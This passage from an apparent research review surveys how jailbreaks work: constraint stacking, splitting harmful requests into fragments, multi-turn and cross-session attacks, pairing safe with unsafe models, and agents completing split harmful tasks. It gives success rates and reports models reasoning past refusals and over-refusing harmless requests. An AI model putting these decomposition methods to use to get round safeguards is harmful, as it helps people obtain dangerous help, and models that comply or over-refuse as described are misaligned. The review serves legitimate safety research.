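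Refusing is also a different kind of task from following most of these constraints, the hardest of which require the model to keep count until the end of the response. A refusal doesn't have to meet the sentence count, avoid the forbidden letter or satisfy any of the other constraints. Overload would have to interfere with the decision to refuse, perhaps by drawing the model's attention away from the harmful part of the request. A test of sentence counts doesn't show whether this happens.

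The benchmark's most relevant data concern refusals of harmless prompts. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable prompts they failed, apparently because they mistook a difficult task for an impossible one. Such refusals made up 17% of GPT-5.5's failures and under 1% of the Llama models'. Failures become more common as constraints accumulate, so GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro probably refused more often when given more constraints. The overload hypothesis predicts the opposite, although refusing a task because it seems impossible doesn't require recognising any danger.

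Anthropic's safety filter blocked 340 of the 4,527 prompts sent to Claude 4.7 Opus, although all of them were harmless. Vasileva left these out of the scores and doesn't report whether the filter blocked longer stacks more often. Comparing block rates by stack length would be an easy first check on how the number of constraints affects a safeguard.

Stronger evidence for crowding-out comes from rules that developers write into a system message. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) describes a stress test based on the system message of a choose-your-own-adventure game. The researchers added more and more guardrails, each an instruction to respond in a certain way if a certain condition arose. The models handled a few reasonably well, but their performance approached zero as the number grew, even though there was no attacker and no instructions conflicted. The newspaper with the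 word puzzle would have reason to worry if "never reveal the answer" were one item in a long list. But the guardrails in this test crowded out one another, so the test provides little evidence about whether a user's formatting requests can displace a refusal that a model learned in training.

Other studies vary something besides the number of constraints. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) presents a benchmark for AI agents in which the user sets a safety constraint early on and the agent later resumes the task, sometimes after a long stretch of harmless conversation. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) reports that a single constraint on the format of an answer can shift models from refusing to complying. If one well-chosen constraint can do that, a model's compliance under ten constraints wouldn't show that the number was responsible.

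A direct test would add harmless, irrelevant constraints one at a time to requests that a model normally refuses, and record the refusal rate at each step. No published study appears to have done this. Such a test would cover only openly harmful requests, so it would not show whether models refuse when they have to infer the harmful aim.

### The attacker needs the constraints to hold

The same collapse makes constraint stacking less effective, because the attack relies on the model following instructions. If the model drops "ends in 'o'" from the newspaper's puzzle, it might answer "organ", and the attack fails without triggering any safeguard.

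The worked example in the previous section needed ten constraints to raise the probability of a restricted answer to about 50%. Across Vasileva's 15 models, the joint pass rate was below 4% with nine constraints. If an attack needs all ten to hold, it will nearly always fail on most models because they will miss at least one.

But some attacks can succeed even if the model follows only some of the constraints. When given ten constraints, GPT-5.5 followed 68% of them on average. In the worked example, following seven of the ten would still give a restricted share of about 11%. Like the example's other figures, this is not a prediction of a real success rate.

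An attacker also doesn't have to use random constraints. Most of the benchmark's difficulty comes from exact counts and patterns that run through a whole text, and an attacker may need neither to steer a model towards a subject. The puzzle's instructions to name an instrument with keys constrain meaning, and the benchmark has no constraints of that kind. Harada and colleagues likewise tested only rules that a program could check. These studies therefore don't show how many constraints on meaning a model can follow at once.

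Retrying a prompt helps an attacker less than one might expect. Vasileva gave three models five attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any response satisfied every constraint. The joint pass rate rose by at most 22 to 24 percentage points, although five independent attempts should have raised it by more than 50. The models worded their responses differently each time but tended to repeat the same failures.

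The protection that comes from poor instruction following is also temporary, since developers are trying to make models follow instructions better. Vasileva finds that asking a model to plan its response first doesn't help, and that the main way to raise the joint pass rate is to make the model more reliable on each constraint. That improvement would help an attacker who needs a particular answer as much as a programmer who needs valid JSON. It would also distinguish between the two hypotheses. Models that can handle more constraints should be safer against long stacks if overload is the danger, but more exposed if steering is the danger, unless they also become better at recognising the constraints' combined effect.

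## Do models refuse a harmful aim that they have to infer?

When the parts of a prompt add up to a dangerous request, a model has to respond to an inferred aim, a purpose that the prompt never states and that the model can work out only by combining the parts.

In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) broke harmful requests that models almost always refuse into incomplete pieces. When the models had to assemble the requests themselves, they fulfilled nearly half of them, even in short prompts. The pieces were fragments of a request rather than constraints on an answer, so the study tests something closely related to constraint stacking.

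### One request in four forms

The researchers began with 100 requests from AdvBench, a public 2023 collection of harmful requests. About two thirds concern computer intrusion or other illegal activities, and the rest range from harassment to copyright violations. A language model then rewrote each request three times, as two, three and four fragments. No fragment states the whole request, but together they imply it.

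| Condition | Fragments | What the model has to do | Average safety ratio without added text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 1 | Read the request | 100% |
| Two parts | 2 | Put the parts together | 60% |
| Chain | 3 | Follow each fragment to the next | 54% |
| Deduction | 4 | Infer a link that no fragment names, then use it | 52% |

A harmless aim such as tuning a piano illustrates the deduction condition. Two fragments might mention 88 keys and a heavy wooden case, while two others mention a lever that tightens strings and a fork that sounds a steady note. The word "piano" never appears, so the reader has to infer it before the lever and the fork make sense as parts of one job.

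Every input ended with the same question, which asked for the complete procedure and mentioned nothing harmful. The shortest version contained only the fragments and this question. For two longer versions, the researchers scattered the fragments through enough text from old books to bring the input to 16,000 or 64,000 tokens. They gave the resulting 1,200 inputs to 15 models. Because the question never changed, differences in results between the conditions must come from how the input presents the request.

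Another model judged the responses. It read the original request and the response, then gave a score from 1, for a refusal, to 5, for a response that completely fulfils the harmful request. Only a 5 counted as unsafe, so

safety ratio = (number of responses that score 1 to 4) / (number of responses)

### How large the gap is

Without added text, the average safety ratio was 100% when the request stated the harmful aim and between 52% and 60% when the model had to infer it. At 64,000 tokens, the ratio was 95% for stated aims and between 40% and 45% for inferred ones.

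Fu and colleagues resampled the 100 requests 10,000 times to see how much these results depend on the choice of requests. The gap between stated and inferred aims was 44 percentage points without added text (95% confidence interval 40 to 48) and 53 points at both longer lengths (49 to 56).

The paper's title emphasises long contexts, but most of the gap is already there when the input is only a few sentences long. That makes the study more relevant to constraint stacking, which doesn't need a long prompt.

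The conditions differ in the number of fragments and how these depend on one another, as well as in the difficulty of the inference, so the fall from 60% to 52% doesn't show that harder inferences make models less safe. The researchers decline to attribute the differences to depth of reasoning. When they repeated the test with two models on HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests, the deduction condition had the highest safety ratio of the three inferred conditions in short prompts.

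In every category of harm, the safety ratio was lower when models had to infer the aim than when the input stated it. Averaged over all models and lengths, the ratio for inferred aims was 33% for computer intrusion and 62% for harassment, while the ratio for stated requests was at least 91% in every category. Some categories contained only a handful of requests, so their individual scores are unreliable.

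### Some models do much better than others

The averages combine models that usually refused with models that hardly ever did. These are the safety ratios of five models in the deduction condition.

| Model | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 67% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 54% | 42% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 93% | 48% | 37% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 29% | 61% | 64% |
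| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 11% | 14% |

General ability doesn't explain this, since Gemini 3 Flash ranked above GPT-5.2 for both mathematics and long queries on LMArena, a public leaderboard. The problem also occurs in non-reasoning models, which answer without first writing out their working. One of them, GPT-4.1, had an average safety ratio of 24% when it had to infer the aim from a short prompt, but a perfect score when the input stated the request.

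GPT-5.2's results show that a capable model can avoid fulfilling most harmful aims that it has to infer, so the ability to combine information doesn't make other models' poor results unavoidable.

The Qwen model's improvement on longer inputs is harder to interpret. It may have become more cautious, or it may have lost track of the fragments and given answers too muddled to help anyone. The judge would count either kind of answer as safe.

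### The models can put the parts together

A model that misses a fragment will tend to give an incomplete answer, which should raise its safety ratio. An inability to combine the fragments therefore can't explain why so many responses were unsafe. It could explain some of the safe responses, though, and if it does, the models are even less inclined to refuse than their safety ratios suggest.

Fu and colleagues checked this with harmless aims from matching subject areas, split up in the same ways. GPT-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and Gemini 3 Flash reconstructed 95% to 100% of these aims in every inferred condition and at every length. GPT-oss-20b, a smaller version of the OpenAI model, was also highly accurate.

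All 18 scores for the two larger tests are exactly 95% or 100%, which suggests that each score is based on only about 20 tasks. The true rates could be somewhat lower, but the contrast with the harmful requests is large. At 64,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Flash reconstructed every harmless aim in the two-part condition, while its safety ratio on the harmful ones was 2%, so it seems to have treated both as ordinary tasks.

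In the chain condition at 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-120b had a safety ratio of 39% on the harmful requests, but it reconstructed all the harmless aims in the control. So it probably didn't give those safe responses merely because it couldn't find the pieces. But the control used different aims, so it can't establish how the model processed any particular harmful request.

Two further experiments suggest that the problem is not simply a failure to find information. Language models often retrieve facts less reliably from the middle of a long text than from either end, but the position of the fragments made little difference to GPT-oss-120b's safety ratio. The subject of the surrounding text mattered much more. At 64,000 tokens, the model's average safety ratio for inferred aims was 40% when the fragments were in unrelated books and 72% when they were in neutral background text on the same subject.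 The researchers suggest that related text makes the harmful aim clearer, while unrelated text hides it.

The distance between fragments also affected GPT-oss-120b. Over inputs of 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, its average safety ratio was 86% when the fragments were next to each other and 68% when they were scattered. For GPT-oss-20b, the figures were 74% and 72%. A constraint stack in a single prompt would normally have its parts close together, so the results for fragments scattered through long books are a poor guide to how often such a stack would succeed, and the results without added text are a better one.

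### More reasoning helps

GPT-oss-120b has three reasoning-effort settings, which affect how much it reasons before it answers. Fu and colleagues used them to vary this without changing the model.

| Effort | Average reasoning tokens | Safety ratio, no added text | Safety ratio, 64,000 tokens | Average over seven lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 72% | 12% | 27% |
| Medium | 220 | 91% | 40% | 65% |
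| High | 599 | 92% | 63% | 80% |

In short prompts, most of the safety gain comes from raising reasoning effort from low to medium. In long prompts, the model continues to get safer at high effort but still fulfils more than a third of the harmful requests. Each additional 100 reasoning tokens raises the average safety ratio by about 22 percentage points between low and medium effort, and by about 4 points between medium and high.

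Raising reasoning effort from low to high improved the average safety ratio most in the deduction condition, from 21% to 81%, compared with 31% to 80% in the two-part condition. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model with a small reasoning budget uses most of it to work out the aim and has little left to consider whether the aim is harmful. *RAPO* (2026), which proposes a training method for safer reasoning, similarly finds that safety reasoning works only if it is adequate for the complexity of the attack.

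The pattern fits this explanation, but it doesn't exclude others. A model may have learned to answer quickly at low effort and so skip a safety check that would need only a few tokens. Either way, the same model with the same knowledge refuses more often when it reasons for longer. But a model that reasons better than another may not be safer. Between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, the model stronger in mathematics was far less safe.

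### Working out an aim and recognising that it is harmful

A model that has worked out an aim must still recognise that it is harmful and then act on that. Fu and colleagues examined GPT-oss-20b's reasoning traces, the working it wrote before each answer, to see where it went wrong. The rate at which it failed to identify the harm fell from 72.7% at low effort to 13.0% at high effort.

When the paper states that models often infer a harmful objective and then comply, "infer" has a limited meaning. At low effort, the model usually works out what to describe without recognising that it shouldn't describe it. SoS-VO's *Research Team Status*, a progress report from the same team, calls this an "activation gap", meaning that the model can recognise the harm but doesn't reliably do so.

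The trace analysis takes its categories from *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which found nearly the opposite pattern. The study examined the reasoning of several models on 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak attempts. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases, the model recognised the harm but then reasoned its way to answering, most often by deciding that adding a warning would be enough. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) examined cases where models reasoned themselves out of a refusal in this way, and found that they had correctly identified the request as harmful in more than 85% of them.

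The two patterns are compatible, because a jailbreak prompt usually contains the harmful request, even if in disguise. The model can detect the request, and it fails later, when choosing how to respond. When the model has to infer the aim and does little reasoning, it fails earlier, by not detecting the harm. Training a model to act on the harm it detects would help with the WildJailbreak prompts, but would do little when the model detects none.

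Other evidence suggests that a model can recognize a request as harmful without refusing it. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models with access to tools retain much of their information about a request's harmfulness, but turn it into refusal differently, and that these refusals are easier to disrupt.

A reasoning trace isn't necessarily an accurate record of why a model answered as it did. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* gives evidence from four open models that the trace at least influences the decision to refuse or comply. The decision varied much less when the researchers held the trace constant, and in some models a small change to the trace's opening sentence could determine whether the model refused. These experiments didn't use inferred aims, and they don't explain why models fail to recognize a harmful aim, for which there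 are several competing accounts.

### A reminder to consider the whole

If models can recognise the harm but don't reliably check for it, telling them to check should help. Fu and colleagues added a system message that asked the model to consider the potential harm of the combined information before responding. They then measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about sensitive subjects.

| Model | Safety ratio, before → after | Over-refusal, before → after |
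|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78% → 99% | 2.3% → 13.3% |
| GPT-oss-20b | 68% → 97% | 4.7% → 11.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% → 76% | 3.3% → 1.7% |

GPT-4.1's improvement is the most informative because the model produces no chain of reasoning before its answer. An instruction to consider the whole was enough to prevent most harmful responses. But the model still fulfilled about a quarter of the harmful requests, and a developer who writes such a message for a real product won't know what form an attack will take.

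The other two models improved, but they also declined more legitimate requests. The measure understates the harm to users because it counts only complete refusals, not vague or heavily hedged answers to reasonable questions.

Training for caution can lead to much more over-refusal. Fu and colleagues tested two reasoning models that had undergone additional safety training, with methods called STAR-1 and SafePath, and found over-refusal rates of 41.2% and 36.4%. A safety ratio means little without an over-refusal rate, because a model that refused every request would score 100% on safety.

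Mao and colleagues measured a different drawback of the same two methods. On Qwen3-32B, STAR-1 reduced the average score on four tests of mathematics, science and programming from 86% to 77%, and SafePath reduced it to 73%. They had an interest in the result because they were comparing these methods with one of their own, but they report using the original code and settings.

Commercial models also over-refuse. *RefusalBench* (2026) includes 12 harmless prompts about biological research and ran each one five times per model. Claude Opus 4.7 refused in 55 of the 60 trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 25. An assistant that achieved a high safety ratio by refusing harmless requests like these would be of little use to a biologist.

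### How far the numbers depend on the test

AdvBench has been public for years, and developers may have trained their models to refuse its requests or close variants of them. This would raise the scores for stated requests and exaggerate the gap. The rerun on HarmBench partly shows how much the choice of requests matters.

For GPT-oss-120b at 64,000 tokens, the gap between stated and inferred aims was 50 percentage points on the full set of 520 AdvBench requests, but 22 points on 100 requests from HarmBench. In short prompts, it was 9 points on AdvBench and 3 on HarmBench. Fu and colleagues describe the two sets of results as consistent. They agree in direction, but the gap is more than twice as large on AdvBench at both lengths.

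Familiarity with the stated requests accounts for little of the difference. At 64,000 tokens, the model's safety ratio on AdvBench was 97% for stated requests and 46% for inferred aims. On HarmBench, it was 91% for stated requests and 69% for inferred aims. HarmBench is also public, so familiarity could have affected the results on both benchmarks, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the requests.

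It matters less which model writes the fragments. When a Qwen model wrote new fragments for the same AdvBench requests, GPT-oss-20b's scores changed by an average of 3.4 points.

The scoring is more lenient than a reader might assume. A response that contains clearly prohibited content but doesn't directly fulfil the request scores 4 and counts as safe, so a safety ratio of 60% doesn't mean that the model refused 60% of the time. Three automated judges gave identical scores to at least 96% of responses in a sample from four models, so the choice of judge has little effect on the results. The judges could still share mistakes, and the researchers acknowledge that human evaluation would help.

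The fragments are also less harmless than the design implies. An independent model checked all 300 sets and confirmed that no fragment stated a complete request, but it found that 161 sets (53.7%) contained at least one fragment with some cue to danger. Models that failed on these sets either missed the cue or detected it and complied anyway. A stack of truly harmless constraints would contain no such cue, so its aim might be harder to recognise.

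A fragment can also contain technical details of the harmful answer, so the model may get the worst score partly by arranging material the attacker already had. This is still a failure to refuse, but the score doesn't measure how much the attacker gained. In constraint stacking, the attacker supplies only the limits and the model has to provide the content.

These fragments differ from a stack of constraints in two other important ways. The fragments are meant to point to a single aim, which the final question asks the model to carry out, whereas a stack may leave harmless answers available. But the fragments included nothing to discourage the models from refusing, such as a ban on apologies and warnings. The results therefore can't be used to estimate a success rate for constraint stacking, or even a rough upper or lower limit on it.

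The researchers also used fixed inputs, so no attacker adjusted them after a failure or spread them over several turns. The study shows that many models will fulfil a harmful aim they have to infer, which constraint stacking requires. It leaves open how often an attacker could lead a model to such an aim using constraints alone.

### Models released since

Developers have released newer versions of most of the models in the study, but no other group appears to have repeated the experiment on them. Most of the evidence on these versions comes from the developers' own reports, which use different tests.

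OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports in its overview of results that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and makes fewer unnecessary refusals. It mentions improvement in severe cases where the risk comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request. These cases sound closer than most safety tests to ones where a model must infer a harmful aim. But improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't show how often GPT-6 Astra still fails.

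Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about a request's end goal earlier in a conversation than Sonnet 4.6 did, for example by asking what something is for before making it. Asking could be a good response to a suspicious set of constraints, since it inconveniences an honest user much less than a refusal does. In coding tests related to cybersecurity, however, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also declined more legitimate ones.

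Newer models aren't always safer, even when a request is openly harmful. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, though it rarely refused harmless ones. Safety instructions in the system message improved its behaviour, as they did for all three models in the study of inferred aims.

The most recent independent evidence concerns stereotypes and other social harms. *When Humans Leave Context Unsaid* (Chen, Zi and colleagues, 2026) reports that models including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 remain vulnerable to attacks in which the harm is implied.

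Anyone who repeats the experiment on current models will have to count the model's refusals separately from prompts blocked by the filters around it. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 refused 790 of 7,664 prompts. A safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs, stopped another 794, of which 517 came from the harmless part of the test set. If a rerun recorded only whether the user got an answer, a classifier block, perhaps triggered by a single suspicious word in one fragment, could be mistaken for the model recognising a harmful aim.

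## What changes when the constraints are spread over turns or conversations?

In the tests of inferred aims, every model received all the fragments in one input. An attacker can instead spread the fragments over the turns of one conversation, where the model can still put them together, or over separate conversations, where it can't.

### Steering one conversation step by step

Suppose the puzzle reader asks the newspaper's chatbot to list some musical instruments. Over the next three turns, she asks which of them have five letters, which of those end in "o", and which of those have keys. The last answer is "piano", which the chatbot must not reveal. But "piano" was already on the previous list, next to cello, banjo and bongo, so the final request adds little to the one before. To detect the problem, the chatbot has to compare the request with its rule about the day's answer rather than with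 the previous turn.

Many safety tests send one prompt and score one response, so they can't detect this. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, write a model's response in turn t as

rₜ = M(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁)

where M is the model, qₜ is the newest prompt, and Hₜ₋₁ is everything that both sides have written so far. In a single-prompt test, H is empty. The test therefore misses any weakness that depends on H, such as a tendency to continue a task the model has already begun.

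Extra turns also give the attacker feedback, so after a refusal they can rephrase the request, try something else or start again. These retries would help even if the conversation didn't steer the model, because each one is another chance to succeed. A high attack success rate over several turns can therefore come from repeated attempts, gradual steering or both, and only gradual steering resembles constraint stacking.

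The test closest to the technique is in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024), which reports that identical content could succeed or fail depending on whether it arrived in one prompt or over several turns. Protection against either format didn't guarantee protection against the other. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that people who attacked models over several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time. Developers have long since replaced the models in both studies. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that success rises with the number of turns, though its single-turn and multi-turn attacks used different prompts for the same aims.

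### Ten models under an adaptive attack

*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, December 2025) tested ten models with TEMPEST, an automated attack in which one language model writes prompts for another. The attack runs up to six conversations in parallel, each up to five turns long, and abandons those that make little progress. The study used the same 100 harmful requests for every model, taken from the public collection JailbreakBench.

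The attack succeeded on 96% to 100% of requests for six models and on 42% to 78% for the other four. Model size made no clear difference. The two models with a 100% success rate have 12 billion and 675 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

These figures provide little evidence about gradual steering. The attack succeeded against the six weakest models after an average of 1.0 to 3.6 turns, and one of them nearly always failed on the first prompt, so for that model the attack was effectively single-turn. The averages for the four stronger models range from 9.8 to 22.7 turns. Conversations were limited to five turns, so these averages must combine turns from several conversations. That suggests repeated attempts until one worked, rather than gradual steering within a single conversation. Young also took the single-turn success rates from earlier studies of other models,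 so the experiment doesn't measure what the extra turns contributed.

The search took about 900 queries in total for the easiest model to attack and more than 24,000 for the hardest, including queries to the attacking model and the judge. Zhang and colleagues found that the ranking of attacks changed substantially when they held the search budget and the judge constant, so a success rate partly measures how much searching the attacker could do.

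The judging probably raised Young's figures somewhat. DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the attacks, was the main judge of whether they had worked, and was one of the ten targets. A separate safety classifier agreed with it on 78.8% of a sample of 500 conversations. In 74 of the 106 disagreements, only DeepSeek V3.1 labeled the response harmful, and in the other 32 only the classifier did. Young acknowledges that the reported rates may be slightly too high.

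An error of that size can't explain the most useful result, a gap between two models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2 had an attack success rate of 97%, while Kimi K2 Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, had a rate of 42%. This fits Fu and colleagues' finding that the same model refuses more inferred aims when it reasons for longer. But this is only one pair of models, and they may also differ in their training. Young also cautions that the benefit may not hold against attacks that target the reasoning itself.

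### Single prompts and conversations compared

Cisco, a networking company that also sells security products, tested 15 commercial models, using 2,006 single prompts and an average of about 466 multi-turn attacks per model (Conley and Chang, 2026, *Proprietary Problems*). The table lists six of the 15 configurations to show the range. The last column is calculated rather than measured. It gives 1 − (1 − p)⁵, the success rate that an attacker would have with five independent tries at the single-prompt rate p.

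| Model | Single prompt | Multi-turn | Five independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% | 88% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% | 75% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% | 88% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 had almost equal single-prompt results, but GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often over several turns. For eight of the 15 models, the single-prompt and multi-turn failure rates differed by more than 15 percentage points. Five of these models did worse over several turns, and the three that did better all belong to Amazon's Nova family.

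Judging by the last column, repeated attempts could account for much of the increase in some models. For Claude Opus 4.5, five attempts would raise the rate from 2% to about 10%, close to the 11% that Conley and Chang measured. For GPT-5.4, they would raise it to only 13%, about half the measured rate, so the conversation itself may have weakened that model's refusals. Five is arbitrary, and real attempts aren't independent. A request that fails once is more likely to fail again, which makes the column's estimates too high, but an attacker who learns from each refusal does better than one who simply repeats the request.

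The single prompts also used narrower manipulations, such as paraphrase and impersonation, while the conversations used broader strategies, such as adopting a persona or recasting a refused request. A model that is unusually weak against one of the single-prompt manipulations would appear to improve over several turns, which might explain the Nova results. Conley and Chang describe their design as comparative rather than causal. They chose many of the prompts for their likelihood of success, so the rates don't estimate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

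Grok 4.1 Fast provides a cleaner comparison because only the reasoning setting changed between tests. Turning reasoning on reduced the multi-turn attack success rate from 88% to 43%, a drop of 45 percentage points, compared with 55 points for the two Kimi models. The single-prompt rate fell by only 10 points. At least for this model, reasoning seems to protect more against multi-turn attacks than against single prompts.

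Cisco has a commercial reason to emphasise weaknesses in AI models, and its report recommends that companies test more. But Cisco also publishes results that complicate its message, including the Nova models' improvement. It acknowledges that it tested models without the system messages and filters a finished product would have, so a deployed product might do better.

Neither Cisco nor Young tested conversations in which every turn is harmless, so their results don't show how often harmless constraints alone would cause a model to stop refusing. They do show that a model can refuse after one prompt and still comply later in a conversation.

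### Do weak techniques reinforce each other?

Several turns also let an attacker combine techniques. In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested whether two weak techniques are stronger together, as two constraints narrow the options more than one does. They took twelve simple ways of rewriting a harmful request, applied every ordered pair of different rewritings (132 in all) to 520 requests from AdvBench, and sent the results to three older models.

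A pair counted as reinforcing only if both rewritings were still recognisable in the final prompt and the pair succeeded more often than either rewriting alone. Depending on the model, 5% to 14% of the pairs qualified, and no pair improved consistently on all three models. In most of the other pairs, one rewriting erased or weakened the other, or the combination made no useful difference. When a pair beat its weaker member, it was often because the stronger member worked well by itself.

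The percentages are low partly because Bugnot and colleagues first set aside about half of the pairs, in which the two rewritings rarely survived together. Reinforcing pairs make up roughly 10% to 28% of the rest, which is still a minority. A determined attacker could also choose the order of the rewritings adaptively or combine more than two, neither of which the researchers did.

Each rewriting was also an attack by itself, unlike the constraints in a stack. The results suggest that combining jailbreak techniques doesn't reliably produce a stronger one, but they provide little evidence about whether harmless constraints can single out a restricted answer.

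### When no conversation contains the whole

When the puzzle reader asks in a new conversation which instruments have keys, her words are the same as a music student's. Reasoning for longer would not help the model tell the two apart, because the conversation contains no evidence of her purpose. Better judgement could correct a failure to notice a pattern, but not the lack of evidence when requests are spread over separate conversations.

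The pieces of a real task are rarely so neutral. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a harmless robotics project, which someone could split into questions about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. The questions seem to have little in common, but their answers can be combined. The researchers had one language model split each of 600 harmful aims into five questions. Eight other models answered the questions, and the first model combined the answers.

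On average, the models refused 3.2% of the questions outright, partly refused another 7.2%, and answered the remaining 90% without refusing. GPT-5.2 refused only 1.8% outright but partly refused 19.2%, the highest share of any model. This suggests that it often detected some risk, but its answers were still useful to the attacker compared with those of other models. A partial refusal may withhold the most alarming detail and still provide much of what the attacker needs.

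DeepSeek's chat model refused 11.1% of the questions outright, and other models' answers tended to be more useful for the harmful aims. This is a safety benefit, but because the questions were meant to look harmless, the model is likely to also refuse some honest users who ask similar things.

Larger models may make the problem worse. In the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, combining a larger model's answers could produce output that was more useful for the harmful aim. Four language models compared the outputs in pairs, so the result shows which output was more useful but doesn't measure how dangerous either one was.

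Liao and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect this. Let R be the probability that a model's combined answers amount to something forbidden. Let R* be the same probability for an ideal model that perfectly reproduces the patterns in the training data. For k questions, they prove that

|R − R*| ≤ √(½ × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ))

where Δᵢ measures how much the model's answers to question i differ from the ideal model's. As models improve, the differences shrink and R moves closer to R*. If the training data already contains all the pieces of a forbidden answer, R* may be high, and a better model will tend to approach it.

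The theorem doesn't imply that R must rise as models improve, because R could also approach R* from above. The bound is also loose. With five questions and a difference of 0.4 for each, the right-hand side equals 1, which places no limit on the gap between two probabilities. Since Δᵢ covers a complete answer, which may be hundreds of words long, it could easily exceed 0.4 even for a very good model. The comparisons between larger and smaller models are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

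### Combining a safe model with an unsafe one

The attacker can also use more than one model. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) points out that many harmful tasks have a difficult but harmless part and an easy but harmful part. A capable model with good safety training will do the difficult part, and a weaker model that rarely refuses can do the rest.

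In one of their experiments, the goal was to produce working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, never succeeded alone because it nearly always refused. Llama 2 70B, a weaker model, succeeded in 2% of cases because it usually lacked the skill. Together, the two models succeeded in 43% of cases.

The researchers also tested whether splitting the task was enough without a second model. Llama 2 70B succeeded in only 3% of cases when it handled both parts, so nearly all of the gain came from combining the models. The gain was much smaller for some other pairs. Mixtral 8x7B, a weak model that was better at the task, succeeded in 25% of cases alone and in at most 31% with help. GPT-4 judged all of these results.

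In this experiment, Claude 3 Opus wrote only ordinary, secure programs. Nobody jailbroke it, and it produced nothing its developer would want it to withhold. More safety training could have prevented the misuse only by making the model refuse normal programming work.

The problem persists with newer models. In *Divide, Consult, Conquer*, Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) report that weaker models without safety training completed some harmful tasks by asking aligned models for help with separate parts. The weaker models had failed at these tasks alone, and the aligned models had refused the whole tasks.

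### Agents that carry out split tasks

AI agents can take actions, such as editing files or sending messages, as well as answer questions. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents will carry out a harmful task when it is split into pieces. Its 253 tasks are set in a simulated workplace with databases, file storage, a chat service and a system for managing code, and nearly half involve financial crime or tampering with audit records. *A Browser Extension for Users, a Stress Test for Developers* (Williams, 2026), an article from Carnegie Mellon University, presents DecompBench as a way for developers to find such weaknesses.

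The researchers gave seven agents each task in two forms. One was a single prompt containing the whole task. The other was a series of subtasks, about six on average, and the researchers cleared the conversation history after each one. Clearing the history imitates an attacker who uses a different account for each step. The agent's earlier work remained only as changes to the files, databases and other services.

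Six of the agents gave broadly similar results. The seventh, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused much less from the start.

| Result | Six agents, whole task | Six agents, split task | Qwen3-Coder, whole task | Qwen3-Coder, split task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% | 23.8% | 1.8% |
| Fully completed | 2.8% at most | 42.7–68.3% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

The fall in refusals is larger than it first appears, because a split task counted as refused if the agent refused any of its subtasks. An agent with six subtasks had about six chances to refuse, but it usually refused none of them.

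When agents didn't fully complete a split task, it was usually because they tried and made a mistake. Refusals accounted for between 2.8% and 32.1% of these failures, depending on the agent. More capable agents might therefore complete more of the attacks, though the benchmark has two exceptions. GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer split tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini, and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer than Claude Haiku 4.5. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking.

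The increase in completed tasks has two causes, and the Qwen results help to separate them. When Qwen3-Coder received whole tasks, it attempted about 76% of them and fully completed 15.7% of the total, or about 21% of those it attempted. If splitting had only removed the refusals, it should have completed roughly 21% of all the tasks. When the tasks were split, it completed 32%, which suggests that splitting also made the work easier. Refusals explain more of the difference for the other six agents, but some of their increase probably also comes from easier work.

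The tasks require skill. A small Llama model, modified to no longer refuse, attempted all 253 whole tasks and completed none. An attacker with only that model would gain a lot from a stronger agent's help.

Most of the subtasks appear harmless on their own. Three safety classifiers that hadn't helped build the benchmark each labelled about 97% of them as benign. But each task has six subtasks, so if each subtask had a 3% chance of containing a warning sign, about one task in six would contain at least one. Some refusals may therefore be responses to an imperfect split, and an attacker who split tasks more carefully might face fewer.

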